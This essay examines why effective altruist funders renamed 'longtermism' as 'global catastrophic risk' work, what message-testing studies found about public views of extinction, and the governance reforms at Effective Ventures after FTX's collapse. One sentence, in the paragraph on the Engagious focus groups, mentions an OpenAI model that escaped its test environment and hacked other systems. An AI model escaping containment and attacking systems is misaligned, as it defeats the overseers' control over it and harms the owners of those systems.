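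In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, published the best-known public warning of this period, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". Many leading AI researchers signed it. The statement doesn't address whose lives matter. Since extinction threatens both present and future people, the signatories could agree on the priority without agreeing on how much a future life is worth.

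Alexander used the phrase "you and everyone you know" to tell readers that their own lives were at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did so more bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Funders tended to use less direct language that covered both present and future people. When Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme, it promised better health and greater prosperity if people handle AI well, and warned that AI could "endanger human civilization" if they don't. Readers might value civilisation because they live in it or because of what it could become. Open Philanthropy also mentioned the danger of "humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes". That concern goes well beyond the survival of present people and resembles MacAskill's argument for making the future flourish.

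A researcher at Giving What We Can explained in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the group used "reducing global catastrophic risks" to cover two motives. Some donors want to protect future generations, while others think reducing these risks is the best way to help people alive today. The group would still recommend projects under that heading that "only make sense from a longtermist perspective".

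### Three explanations for the change

The comment was a reply to Tom Barnes, who had described the trend in a short forum post, *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) Barnes listed the new names at Open Philanthropy, Longview and Giving What We Can, and guessed that concern about publicity explained almost all of the changes. He found it disorienting that a movement that had promoted MacAskill's book so energetically disowned the word soon afterwards with so little explanation.

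#### A change of belief

There is little evidence that the organisations stopped believing in longtermism. 80,000 Hours denied changing its values. Giving What We Can was still willing to recommend purely longtermist projects, and its researcher personally found longtermism "very compelling" and was disappointed by the move away from it.

But a field's beliefs can change as new people join, even if no existing member changes their mind. One person who replied to Barnes worked on technical AI safety without being a longtermist, and objected to the assumption that everyone doing the work would always be a longtermist, with other language reserved for the public. On this account, the new label more accurately described a broader group of people. One comment can't show how many non-longtermists there were, but funders who wanted to recruit them had reason to avoid a name that excluded them.

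#### An embarrassing label

The timing gives Barnes's guess some support. Open Philanthropy's Longtermism portfolio and the Longtermism Fund both changed names within about a year of FTX's collapse, when effective altruism was receiving hostile publicity. Berger openly wanted more distance from the movement's brand. Giving What We Can also changed its description of the Emerging Challenges Fund gradually, and the fund made similar grants before and after its renaming, as one would expect if its sponsors had mainly wanted different words.

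Two people close to the changes disputed this. The Giving What We Can researcher said the new name for its cause area "really was not based on PR". Claire Zabel, who had led Open Philanthropy's longtermist community programme, wrote that publicity was not her main reason. She had made her case in *EA and Longtermism* (2023), a post she presented as her own hypothesis, not as Open Philanthropy's official position.

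Zabel had shared a draft of the post in the summer of 2022, months before FTX collapsed. She argued in it that people recruiting for work on AI and other catastrophic risks were using the terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism" out of habit, even when the terms described their interests poorly. She therefore had a reason to change the language before the scandal, but the draft does not explain why Open Philanthropy acted on similar ideas in 2023, when doing so would also help avoid bad publicity.

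Open Philanthropy's earlier decision to drop "near-termist" is also evidence that the scandal doesn't explain everything. In 2021, the funder replaced that inaccurate label about time with a description of the work. It could have dropped "longtermist" for the same reason then, but it kept the word for two more years.

#### Shorter AI timelines

Zabel said that expecting powerful AI sooner had substantially strengthened her preference for the term "global catastrophic risks", because more people now wanted to discuss those dangers directly. Berger had also come to expect more transformative effects from AI. These statements fit the reason he gave for renaming the Longtermism portfolio. 80,000 Hours reorganised its work for the same reason.

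But forecasts about AI can't explain every change. The Longtermism Fund also paid for work on nuclear weapons and pathogens, and faster progress in AI does not make "longtermist" a less accurate description of a workshop on nuclear escalation. Even before 2023, work on all three risks was relevant to people alive at the time, so the label already fit the work poorly. The shorter AI forecasts made this harder to ignore, especially after ChatGPT brought AI to public attention.

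Open Philanthropy most likely dropped the word "longtermism" from its portfolio's name both because it expected advanced AI sooner and because the word had become a growing liability. For the Longtermism Fund, the liability is the more likely explanation, since the sponsors announced no new forecast and continued to fund similar causes. The Long-Term Future Fund closed when its managers left, after most of its work had moved to AI.

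Barnes worried that the new language would push out longtermist projects that aim to improve the future without preventing catastrophes. Open Philanthropy later widened its AI programme to leave room for such projects, and the Transformative AI Fund will consider them too. Both still expect to spend most of their money on preventing catastrophes, so Barnes's concern still applies to how much these projects receive.

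Barnes also thought the new label would probably bring in more money and workers. Another commenter, who worked on surveys at Rethink Priorities, was less sure. They knew of no study that had directly compared the two ways of presenting the work, and said that Rethink Priorities' message tests for other organisations often had surprising results.

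## Experiments on which wording persuades

When funders replaced "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks" in 2023, they had almost no published evidence about which term the public preferred. Rethink Priorities compared the two a year later and found that people preferred the new term by a wide margin. Psychologists have also tested whether longtermist arguments change how people think about extinction, and have found it much easier to change people's judgements than their priorities.

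### The tests MacAskill cited

In his 2022 comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill reported that Rethink Priorities had already tested messages on educated members of the public, in unpublished work. One of the three best messages said that the pandemic had shown the need to prepare for other risks to "humanity's long-term future". Another warned that your children or grandchildren are uncomfortably likely to face some disaster, even if each one is improbable in any given year. The third called for a good future for our children's children and "the children of their children". "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk" as names for the danger.

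MacAskill concluded that longtermism and existential risk get similarly good reactions, and guessed that weak longtermism does slightly better. A reader objected that the first two messages emphasise risk much more than longtermism. The second and third also concern only the next few generations, and the first gives no timescale, so reactions to them are weak evidence of how people react to a view about thousands or millions of years.

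MacAskill gave no sample size or scores, and the same reader could not find the study on Rethink Priorities' website. Rethink Priorities later mentioned these tests in *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, an appeal on Manifund for money to run public tests. It said that more than 80% of its projects were private commissions, many of which it could not share. Broader studies had gone unfunded because they were slightly useful to many organisations but not useful enough for any one to pay for them. Open Philanthropy, which had already dropped "longtermism" from the name of its own portfolio, eventually provided the rest of the money.

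### Comparing the names

Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In one, about 2,100 American adults rated ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". A third saw only the ideas' names, a third only descriptions, and the rest both.

Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and respondents chose it more often than any other item as the one they liked least. Most of the other names scored higher once people saw a description, but longtermism did not. People who read the description without the word were also unenthusiastic, which suggests that the word was not the whole problem. The description gave the weak thesis, that influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" is a key moral priority. When funders changed the label, they therefore also stopped presenting an idea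 that the public liked less than the alternatives.

In another of the studies, about 1,200 British adults rated names paired with descriptions. The last column below gives the share of people Rethink Priorities would expect to rate AI safety above each of the other ideas.

| Idea | Average rating out of 7 | Share expected to prefer AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
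| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Since 4 is the neutral point, the British respondents mildly liked longtermism on average. They rated every idea in the list, so comparison with the other ideas may have lowered longtermism's rating. Rethink Priorities warned that this design is poorly suited to predicting how people would react to seeing only one of the names.

The descriptions in the American study also differed in how concrete they were. The one for global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, while the one for longtermism named no particular danger. A more concrete description of longtermism might do better, and Rethink Priorities cautioned against relying heavily on the results until it had tested more wordings.

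Still, the studies contradict MacAskill's guess, at least for the names alone, because Americans preferred "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". They also support his warning that such things are hard to judge without data. People who bet on six of the comparisons in an online prediction market got four wrong. For example, they gave a 67% chance that the British would like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction.

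### Does mentioning extinction put people off?

In the remaining pilot study, about 1,400 Americans read either a moderate or a more controversial description of several causes. People liked pandemic preparedness equally well whether they read about strengthening health systems or about diseases that "could threaten the destruction of humanity". The researchers suggested that COVID-19 may have made such language seem less alarmist. They could not isolate people's reaction to the word "extinction", because the paired descriptions differed in several ways.

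Warnings about AI have done worse when researchers measure how well they mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Threats to jobs and children were the strongest. This is compatible with the high British rating for AI safety, since people can approve of a cause without feeling moved to act.

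Campaigners may be able to keep catastrophe in the message by mentioning it last. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women held in July and August 2026. The consultancy recommends beginning with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then turning to future catastrophes. Focus groups are good for finding a promising message, but they are too small and unrepresentative to measure how many voters it would persuade.

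The public prefers the term "catastrophic risk" to "longtermism", but warnings about threats to jobs and children seem to persuade people more than either. Longtermists who always choose the most popular wording could therefore end up campaigning for workplace protections that do nothing to prevent extinction.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, which Shulman and Thornley cite, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a premise of longtermism more directly. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Someone who thinks mainly about the deaths should find the step from the first outcome to the second worse than the step from the second to the third, while someone who thinks mainly about the lost future should find the reverse. Schubert and colleagues say that people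 who judge the last step to be worse find extinction "uniquely bad".

They divided 1,251 British participants into five groups and then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| What participants read | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
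| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a far better world for a very long time | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues intended the zebra and infertility versions to reduce the emotional force of the deaths. More people found extinction uniquely bad in these versions, although the American result for infertility could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They found a similar pattern among 196 Oxford students, where the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% to 77% when the scenario specified a very good future.

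The percentages cover only participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Among all participants in each British group, 19% found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future.

The first row of the table supports Shulman and Thornley's claim that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The fourth row is more encouraging for longtermists. In both countries, a short reminder doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, though most Americans still did not.

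The highest figures depend on the researchers having told participants that the future would be better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only about as good as the present. To get the 77% response from the public, longtermists would first have to convince people that a very good future is likely.

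### Agreement and priorities

*The long term future* describes a survey of 403 American graduates about longtermism, run by a researcher helping MacAskill plan his book. The graduates read two passages and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The first, which scored 5.50, argued that future generations matter as much as we do, that society neglects them, and that we can help them. The second, which scored 4.28, argued that we should create as many good lives as we can without making present people worse off, and eventually settle other solar systems.

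The gap seems to favour weak longtermism, but the first passage also described the stakes as "simply astronomical" because there could be five million times as many people in the future as now. Respondents apparently accepted much of the argument from numbers when it supported economic growth, political representation for future people and a lower risk of extinction. They were less enthusiastic about creating more people for its own sake. They slightly preferred a civilisation with a billion people in each generation to an equally happy one with ten billion. Many who strongly preferred the smaller one gave reasons such as scarce resources, which they had been told to disregard.

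Agreement also fell sharply when the survey mentioned a cost. The statement that we should do more to help future generations scored 6.03, but willingness to pay five percentage points more in tax for their sake scored 4.25, barely above neutral. The question specified that the tax would not help the present generation, so it probably understates support for measures such as pandemic prevention. But commenters pointed out that people tend to agree with any pleasant-sounding statement, and that these respondents had just read an argument for longtermism. The researcher accepted that the scores might be inflated but expected their order to hold.

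Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found a similar drop when people had to compare priorities. In one survey, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. In another, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Most people in the first survey did not think extinction was likely enough to come first. Their median estimate was a 5% chance this century, but the median chance they would require to make it the top priority was 30%.

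The researchers then tried to change these priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They asked participants how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Thinking about the city lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it had no clear effect when participants chose between preventing extinction and spending on healthcare, education and three other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher scores favour preventing extinction, those asked about the city averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 for everyone else.

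In a study of 568 people, Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10–15 minutes of training in expected value, including why an unlikely disaster can deserve priority. This reasoning is central to Greaves and MacAskill's case, but the training did not change participants' priorities either.

The public therefore seems to hold something like MacAskill's weak thesis about extinction, that preventing it is *a* priority but not *the* priority. Even this finding depends on how researchers ask the question. The average scores of 0.54 and 0.64 slightly favour preventing extinction over the other issues, but people in the earlier survey ranked it below four of the same five.

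### Concern about present harms

Critics have often argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses one version of this argument, in which warnings of extinction create hype and investment, which draw attention away from current problems. It questions both steps, because ChatGPT may have caused the investment and the fear, and more investment would not necessarily make people ignore present harms.

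According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. This is evidence against the simplest version of the criticism that longtermists make people neglect the present.

The experiment does not answer the objection about budgets. A person can worry about both biased hiring software and the risk of extinction, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the experiment leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. To test that claim, researchers would need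 to study how institutions use their money and time.

### From a good first impression to lasting support

Almost all these studies record what people say shortly after reading a few sentences, and none measures donations. *Partners contexts trials*, a page from a project on marketing effective altruism, argues for experiments in which people make real choices that require them to give something up, because paid survey participants know that they are in a study. Rethink Priorities says it plans to show people realistic advertisements and count how many want to join a mailing list. That would measure interest better than a rating does, though signing up takes almost no effort.

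*Framing EA* (2025), a later study written for Rethink Priorities by Devangana Prasad with contributions from David Moss, reports that 1,453 American adults rated possible taglines for effective altruism's main website. Taglines containing "doing good better", the title of an earlier book by MacAskill, did consistently worse. In a second experiment with 1,006 people, the researchers changed only that phrase, and "doing the most good" again drew more support and interest than "doing good better".

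Manheim, who in 2021 had urged longtermists to adopt a weaker view, doubted that quick approval was the right measure for ideas meant to change how people approach life and charity. Moss replied that the researchers had tested only phrases already judged suitable for other reasons, such as accuracy, and that a tagline may affect little more than whether someone reads the rest of the page. Manheim found this reasonable, but he was uncomfortable with "the most good" as a goal, so he thought the winning phrase worse in some ways. Another commenter recalled that "doing good better" was partly meant to discourage committed members from pushing themselves to burnout. A survey of which phrase people like cannot settle which goal is right. Longtermism's low ratings also do not show that it is false, and the objection from cluelessness would stand even if the ratings had been high.

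Some critics distrust any marketing of a philosophy. Salon (2022) said MacAskill's book offered a version of longtermism "designed for mass consumption" and compared its promotion to manipulation. Rethink Priorities says it does not want advocates to disguise their beliefs, and that testing can help them explain their principles without needlessly putting people off. Advocates can follow this advice by using the more popular description only when it also accurately describes their own reasons.

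The tests also don't address MacAskill's worry that people recruited through fear of extinction might not stay with the cause when circumstances changed. To find out, researchers would have to recruit some people with warnings about AI and others with arguments about future generations, and follow both groups for years. The comparison would be most informative if the facts changed during that time, for example if experts concluded that powerful AI was decades further away than they had thought.

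## Organisational reforms after the FTX collapse

The criticism that followed FTX's collapse in November 2022 concerned who controlled longtermist money and who supervised those people, so better wording could not answer it. Crary reports that FTX's Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main community organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. Both were then projects of Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation of two legally separate charities, one British and one American. It housed about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, with a combined budget of more than $100 million.

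The bankruptcy cost Effective Ventures millions of dollars it had expected to receive and exposed it to claims on money it already had. It agreed to repay about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) gives the fullest account of what changed afterwards. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, admits that some projects had spent money FTX had promised but not yet paid.

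### The Charity Commission inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. It examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had handled conflicts of interest. Two trustees had ties to FTX. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund.

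The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praises the trustees' response to the collapse. They excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about FTX, set aside the FTX money the charity held, and took independent legal advice before returning $4.2 million. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

It was more critical of the period before the collapse. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, and the charity gave them no formal training on the subject. Beckstead and MacAskill had roles at both the charity and FTX's foundation, and it was unclear which one they were acting for at any given time. The charity had financial rules but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

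Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the outcome of the Charity Commission's inquiry, saying that it had "found no wrongdoing". The Commission concluded that there had been "weaknesses within the charity and its governance", which the trustees tried to correct as soon as they could. Both statements can be true, since a charity can have poor procedures without anyone abusing them. But the inquiry covered only the charity's assets and administration, and did not consider whether the movement's leaders should have been more suspicious of Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder.

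### The private investigation and calls for a public one

Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. The investigation ended in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures has not published the details because it says doing so could expose people who spoke in confidence and waive its legal privilege.

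Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from one of the boards in 2023, wanted an external investigation with public results. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX*, a forum post, quotes her view that leaders had made "extensive and significant mistakes" and that some had had warning signs about Bankman-Fried. Mintz's finding does not resolve her concern, because someone can have good reason to distrust a donor without knowing that he is committing a crime.

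Robinson opposed a further investigation. He thought any new facts would have to come from people with private information, who would probably insist on anonymity, and that granting it would prevent the investigator from publishing enough to restore trust. He also thought sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, and that one from outside might not understand it. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

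These are reasonable doubts about an investigation meant to restore trust. They carry less weight for one meant to prevent a repeat, since an investigator can recommend better procedures without naming sources. Robinson answers that journalists and the courts had probably left little useful to discover. By then he led the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he was partly judging whether his own organisation needed more scrutiny.

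### New rules at Effective Ventures

Before the collapse, neither charity had a chief executive, and volunteer boards made the main decisions. Each charity appointed an interim chief executive within about two months. By October 2024 all the pre-collapse board members had left, for reasons including burnout, a misconduct allegation and, in Kagan's case, disagreement with the leadership. When choosing replacements, the boards paid more attention to integrity and operational experience and less to philosophy and familiarity with effective altruism.

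New board members now declare their investments, gifts and close relationships, and all members must disclose any conflict of interest when they vote. Staff must report personal relationships that affect hiring, grants or management.

Effective Ventures' whistleblowing policy had lacked clear procedures. The organisation named several people staff could approach, created forms for contacting the boards anonymously, and offered British staff an independent source of advice. It does not promise complete confidentiality, because an investigation may require it to reveal who complained.

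Effective Ventures also checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. It keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept, and at least one project has decided not to approach a donor as a result. Robinson doubts that these checks would have exposed FTX, because the screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. He thinks finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit. But Effective Ventures now also gives more weight to judgements of a donor's character, which might have helped if some leaders had warning signs at the time, as Kagan says.

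In late 2022, Effective Ventures began requiring staff and board members to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. MacAskill tried several times to publish something, but the organisation's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. Effective Ventures relaxed the policy considerably in February 2023. Robinson believes the policy seriously damaged the movement's ability to understand what had happened and contributed to a loss of trust in its leaders. He is unsure whether it was a mistake, since it may also have prevented lawsuits.

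### Separating the projects

In late 2023 the boards decided to turn the projects into independent organisations, which they expected to take up to two years. Under the old structure, legal action over one project's donor could threaten every other project's money. Separation also gives each project its own board. *EV updates*, Robinson's announcement of the decision, argues that decentralisation will make the movement more resilient.

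The separation has limits. EA Funds was a separate project under Effective Ventures, but by August 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism housed EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but not as part of these reforms. The institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with its host, Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had stopped it from raising money and hiring staff in 2020, two years before FTX failed. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

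### The reform "task force"

Effective Ventures could change only its own rules. Julia Wise, who worked on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Ozzie Gooen, who ran a small research institute, tried to find reforms for the wider movement. In *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* (2023), they announced a task force that would recommend the most promising ideas but would not conduct a retrospective on FTX. By June they had renamed it a "project", explaining in *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023) that the first name had given wrong impressions.

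In November 2023, Wise, Gooen and Donald reported in *Project on organizational reforms in EA* that the project had taken about two person-months, mostly Wise's. She had interviewed about 20 people in six countries and catalogued nearly all of the past year's forum discussion of reform. In *2023 project on reforms in EA*, Wise and colleagues list the finished documents, which include advice for boards, conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers, a guide to whistleblowing, and lessons from organisations with serious leadership failures.

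The team left the larger tasks to others. It wanted the movement to build more capacity to investigate suspicious people and organisations, share risk management, and comprehensively investigate its links with FTX. The team believed nobody was conducting such an investigation. Few proposals seemed like clear improvements, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a given reform would help or do harm. The project could advise organisations but had no power to make them follow its advice.

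### What the critics had asked for

Critics had made many of their demands before FTX collapsed. In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised effective altruists' usual approach to existential risk. Cremer then drew up a list of proposals, *EA Structural Reforms*, with comments from Kemp. She sent it to funders and offered to write out her reasons if she got "a clear signal that this is worth my time". After the collapse, she argued in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that the movement needed to become humbler and more decentralised.

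*Doing EA Better* (2023), a forum post by about ten anonymous effective altruists, took up many of Cremer's ideas and set deadlines for them. They had written most of the post, which runs to more than 20,000 words, before FTX collapsed. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing funding and jobs. As evidence that criticism was risky, they claimed that senior figures had tried to stop publication of "Democratising Risk", largely for fear of offending funders.

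The table sets the critics' main demands, including Kagan's, against the responses.

| Demand | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Give whistleblowers legal, financial and social support | Effective Ventures improved its own procedures, and the reform project wrote a guide | Partly adopted |
| Report conflicts of interest in grantmaking in detail | Effective Ventures tightened its internal declarations, and the reform project advised grantmakers | Partly adopted |
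| Screen donors and publish a list of sources to refuse | Effective Ventures screens large donors but keeps its list private | Partly adopted |
| Employ more people from outside the movement | Effective Ventures values experience more, but still wants board members who know the movement | Partly adopted |
| Break up central institutions, including the big funders | Effective Ventures separated its projects, but the largest funder stayed whole | Partly adopted |
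| Hold a public investigation into the links with FTX | Robinson thought it would cost too much and was unlikely to succeed | Rejected with reasons |
| Halve reliance on the movement's own funders within five years | The reform project favoured a wider range of funders but thought this hard to achieve | Not adopted |
| Make funding decisions collectively within five years | Leaders had rejected even small experiments with little explanation, according to *Doing EA Better* | Rejected |
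| Let members elect and recall leaders | Effective Ventures' boards consulted project leaders on new members but held no elections | Left alone |
| List every institution's funders on its website | Neither Effective Ventures nor the reform project reported acting on this | Left alone |
| Set up a foundation to investigate and criticise the movement | Neither reported acting on this | Left alone |

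Effective Ventures adopted rules that one might expect of any large charity, but not the proposals that would have given ordinary members control over money or appointments.

Even separating its projects did little to spread financial power. *Doing EA Better* points out that almost all of the movement's organisations had started or grown with money from Open Philanthropy. A project with its own board may still depend on that money, and FTX's failure removed the largest alternative. Other donors have since given more through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so the money comes from more varied sources, but the same organisation still advises on how to spend it.

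### Minor reforms or impractical demands?

Some critics thought the movement's leaders had faced too few consequences. The philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) wrote that Bankman-Fried was now facing accountability, which the movement's founders had "always struggled to escape". In *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows*, a forum contributor was surprised that there had been so little public discussion of adopting Cremer's reforms. The contributor thought many of them, such as whistleblower protection, were obviously worthwhile, but accepted that democratic funding would be more complicated.

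Others blamed the proposals. Jason (2023), in *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, argued that many discussions of governance had been too vague to help, and suggested raising a modest sum to pay people to develop the ideas. Cremer's plan for collective funding leaves much open, including who votes and under what system, but *EA Structural Reforms* had already asked institutions to hire someone full-time to work out such details and to begin with small experiments. Two person-months of work on the entire subject of reform was too little to show that collective funding was impractical.

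Some demands were unrealistic. *Doing EA Better* called for institutions to put strategy, funding and hiring policy under democratic control within three years, and for funders to back "heretical" work enthusiastically. A reader commented on a later instalment, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, that no movement would enthusiastically fund critics who, like Crary, call it morally corrupt.

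Evidence on hiring outsiders is mixed. Robinson thinks the movement undervalues professional experience, especially in law and finance. But a commenter on his post had listed every major problem they knew of at Effective Ventures and found that outside experts did better than insiders in some cases and worse in about as many others.

Critics have the stronger argument on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, which Effective Ventures could have dealt with much earlier. Robinson concedes that many of the reforms would have been wise before the crisis, and that rushing them through afterwards cost far more in legal fees.

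The case for elections is weaker. *Doing EA Better* describes the average effective altruist as a fairly young white man from a well-off family in a rich Western country. Letting a few thousand such people vote would spread power within the movement without giving any to the poor people it tries to help. The post recognises this problem and calls for broader recruitment and outside oversight.

Elections would also give the movement limited power over donors. The post objects that MacAskill tried to broker a deal between Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk over the purchase of Twitter without consulting anyone, and suggests a referendum on decisions of that size. A vote might have stopped MacAskill, but Bankman-Fried could still have spent his fortune as he pleased. The post's better remedy is to ask donors to commit much of their wealth in advance to trusts that the movement controls.

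### Which criticisms can governance answer?

The reforms at Effective Ventures substantially answered criticisms of poor oversight but did much less to reduce the concentration of power. They also do not address Crary's objection that private foundations control money that voters could otherwise have had a say in spending. Even a perfectly democratic foundation would be accountable to its members rather than to the public.

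Governance reform also cannot settle whether longtermism is true. A charity with excellent accounts and an independent board can still prefer a tiny chance of preventing extinction to saving a thousand people for certain. The journalist Dylan Matthews, whom Chappell quotes in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, thought the underlying problem was a "deeply immature and myopic" movement culture rather than longtermism itself. If he is right, neither the scandal nor the reforms are good evidence for or against longtermism.

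Governance matters to the evidence behind longtermist priorities. *Doing EA Better* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who noted that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the danger to the fund, and therefore doubted that they could predict existential risks. The comparison is imperfect because fraud is deliberately concealed, unlike a risk such as an asteroid impact. But the post also argues that the movement's views suit its donors suspiciously well, since people who made their fortunes in computing worry most about AI, and that members fear losing their funding if they disagree.

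If so, outsiders have reason to discount the movement's estimates of risk, especially for AI safety, where Greaves and MacAskill concede they have no hard quantitative evidence. Stricter rules for trustees would not make those estimates more reliable. Forecasts by people who do not depend on longtermist funders would help more, as would funding for researchers who expect to find the risks are small.

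## Charges of motte-and-bailey and bait-and-switch

Some critics suspect longtermists of telling the public one thing while believing another, and better-run charities would not satisfy them. They accuse longtermists of a motte-and-bailey, retreating to a modest claim whenever somebody challenges the bold one. They also accuse effective altruists of a bait-and-switch, using global poverty to attract people and then moving them to work on the far future.

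### What each charge requires

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte-and-bailey" in 2005, in an attack on postmodernist writing. In a medieval castle, the motte was a mound with a tower, easy to defend but unpleasant to live in. The bailey was the land around it, where people wanted to be but could not hold off a serious attack. Shackel compared the bailey to a bold claim that its supporters want to use, and the motte to a modest claim that they can defend but care less about.

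Suppose a shop advertises that its herbal tea cures cancer. When a doctor objects, the owner says he meant only that diet affects health. The next day the same advertisement is back in the window. His answer is true but does not support the advertisement. If he had taken the advertisement down for good, he would have conceded the doctor's point.

A bait-and-switch can happen without anyone raising a challenge. For example, a charity might recruit volunteers for a soup kitchen and then steer them into a political campaign it had never mentioned. The table lists four questions and the answers that would support each charge.

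| Question | Motte-and-bailey | Bait-and-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same speaker hold both claims? | Yes | Not necessarily, since different members of one organisation can divide the work |
| Does the speaker hide the bold claim from the audience? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Does the speaker's conduct depend on the bold claim? | Usually | Yes, because recruits end up serving it |
| Does the speaker return to the bold claim once the challenge has passed? | Yes | Not necessarily |

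Someone who openly holds both claims, and gives a separate argument for each, is guilty of neither.

### MacAskill's reasons for promoting the weaker claim

MacAskill has argued for both the weak and the strong thesis, so the charge of motte-and-bailey fits him better than it fits most longtermists. In his 2022 comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he favoured promoting the weak thesis because he was more confident of it and because it "gets almost all the value". He reasoned that strong longtermism usually recommends the same actions "on the current margin" (at today's levels of spending).

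The first reason is sound whatever he thinks of the strong thesis. If protecting future generations is *the* key moral priority, it is also *a* key moral priority, so nobody can consistently be more confident in the strong claim than in the weak one.

The second reason gives the critics' charge more support. Suppose an advocate can persuade 40% of an audience of the weak claim but only 10% of the strong one, and that people who accept the weak claim do 95% as much for the future. For every 100 listeners, the weak message then achieves as much as 38 converts to strong longtermism would, while the strong message produces only 10. An advocate who secretly cared only about strong longtermist goals would therefore choose the weak message, but so would someone who believed only the weak claim, and the choice doesn't reveal which of them an advocate is.

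MacAskill added that he gets nervous about any plan that doesn't promote "what we fundamentally believe or care about". He made an exception for "a weaker version" of those beliefs if it is "on track" to the real goal. A critic can fairly read this as approving a modest claim because of where it leads. But he also called weak longtermism "really robustly true", and preferred it to talk of existential risk because it was closer to his fundamental beliefs. One reader welcomed the weaker thesis "from a marketing perspective".

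At about the same time, MacAskill told the journalist Sigal Samuel that he was sympathetic to strong longtermism and thought it was probably right. He therefore held both claims while promoting the weak one. He was open about the strong claim, having published the case for it in 2019 and 2021. But a reader who knew only his best-selling book could easily have thought that he accepted only the weak claim. On the book's last page, he says he does not know how much people today should sacrifice for future generations.

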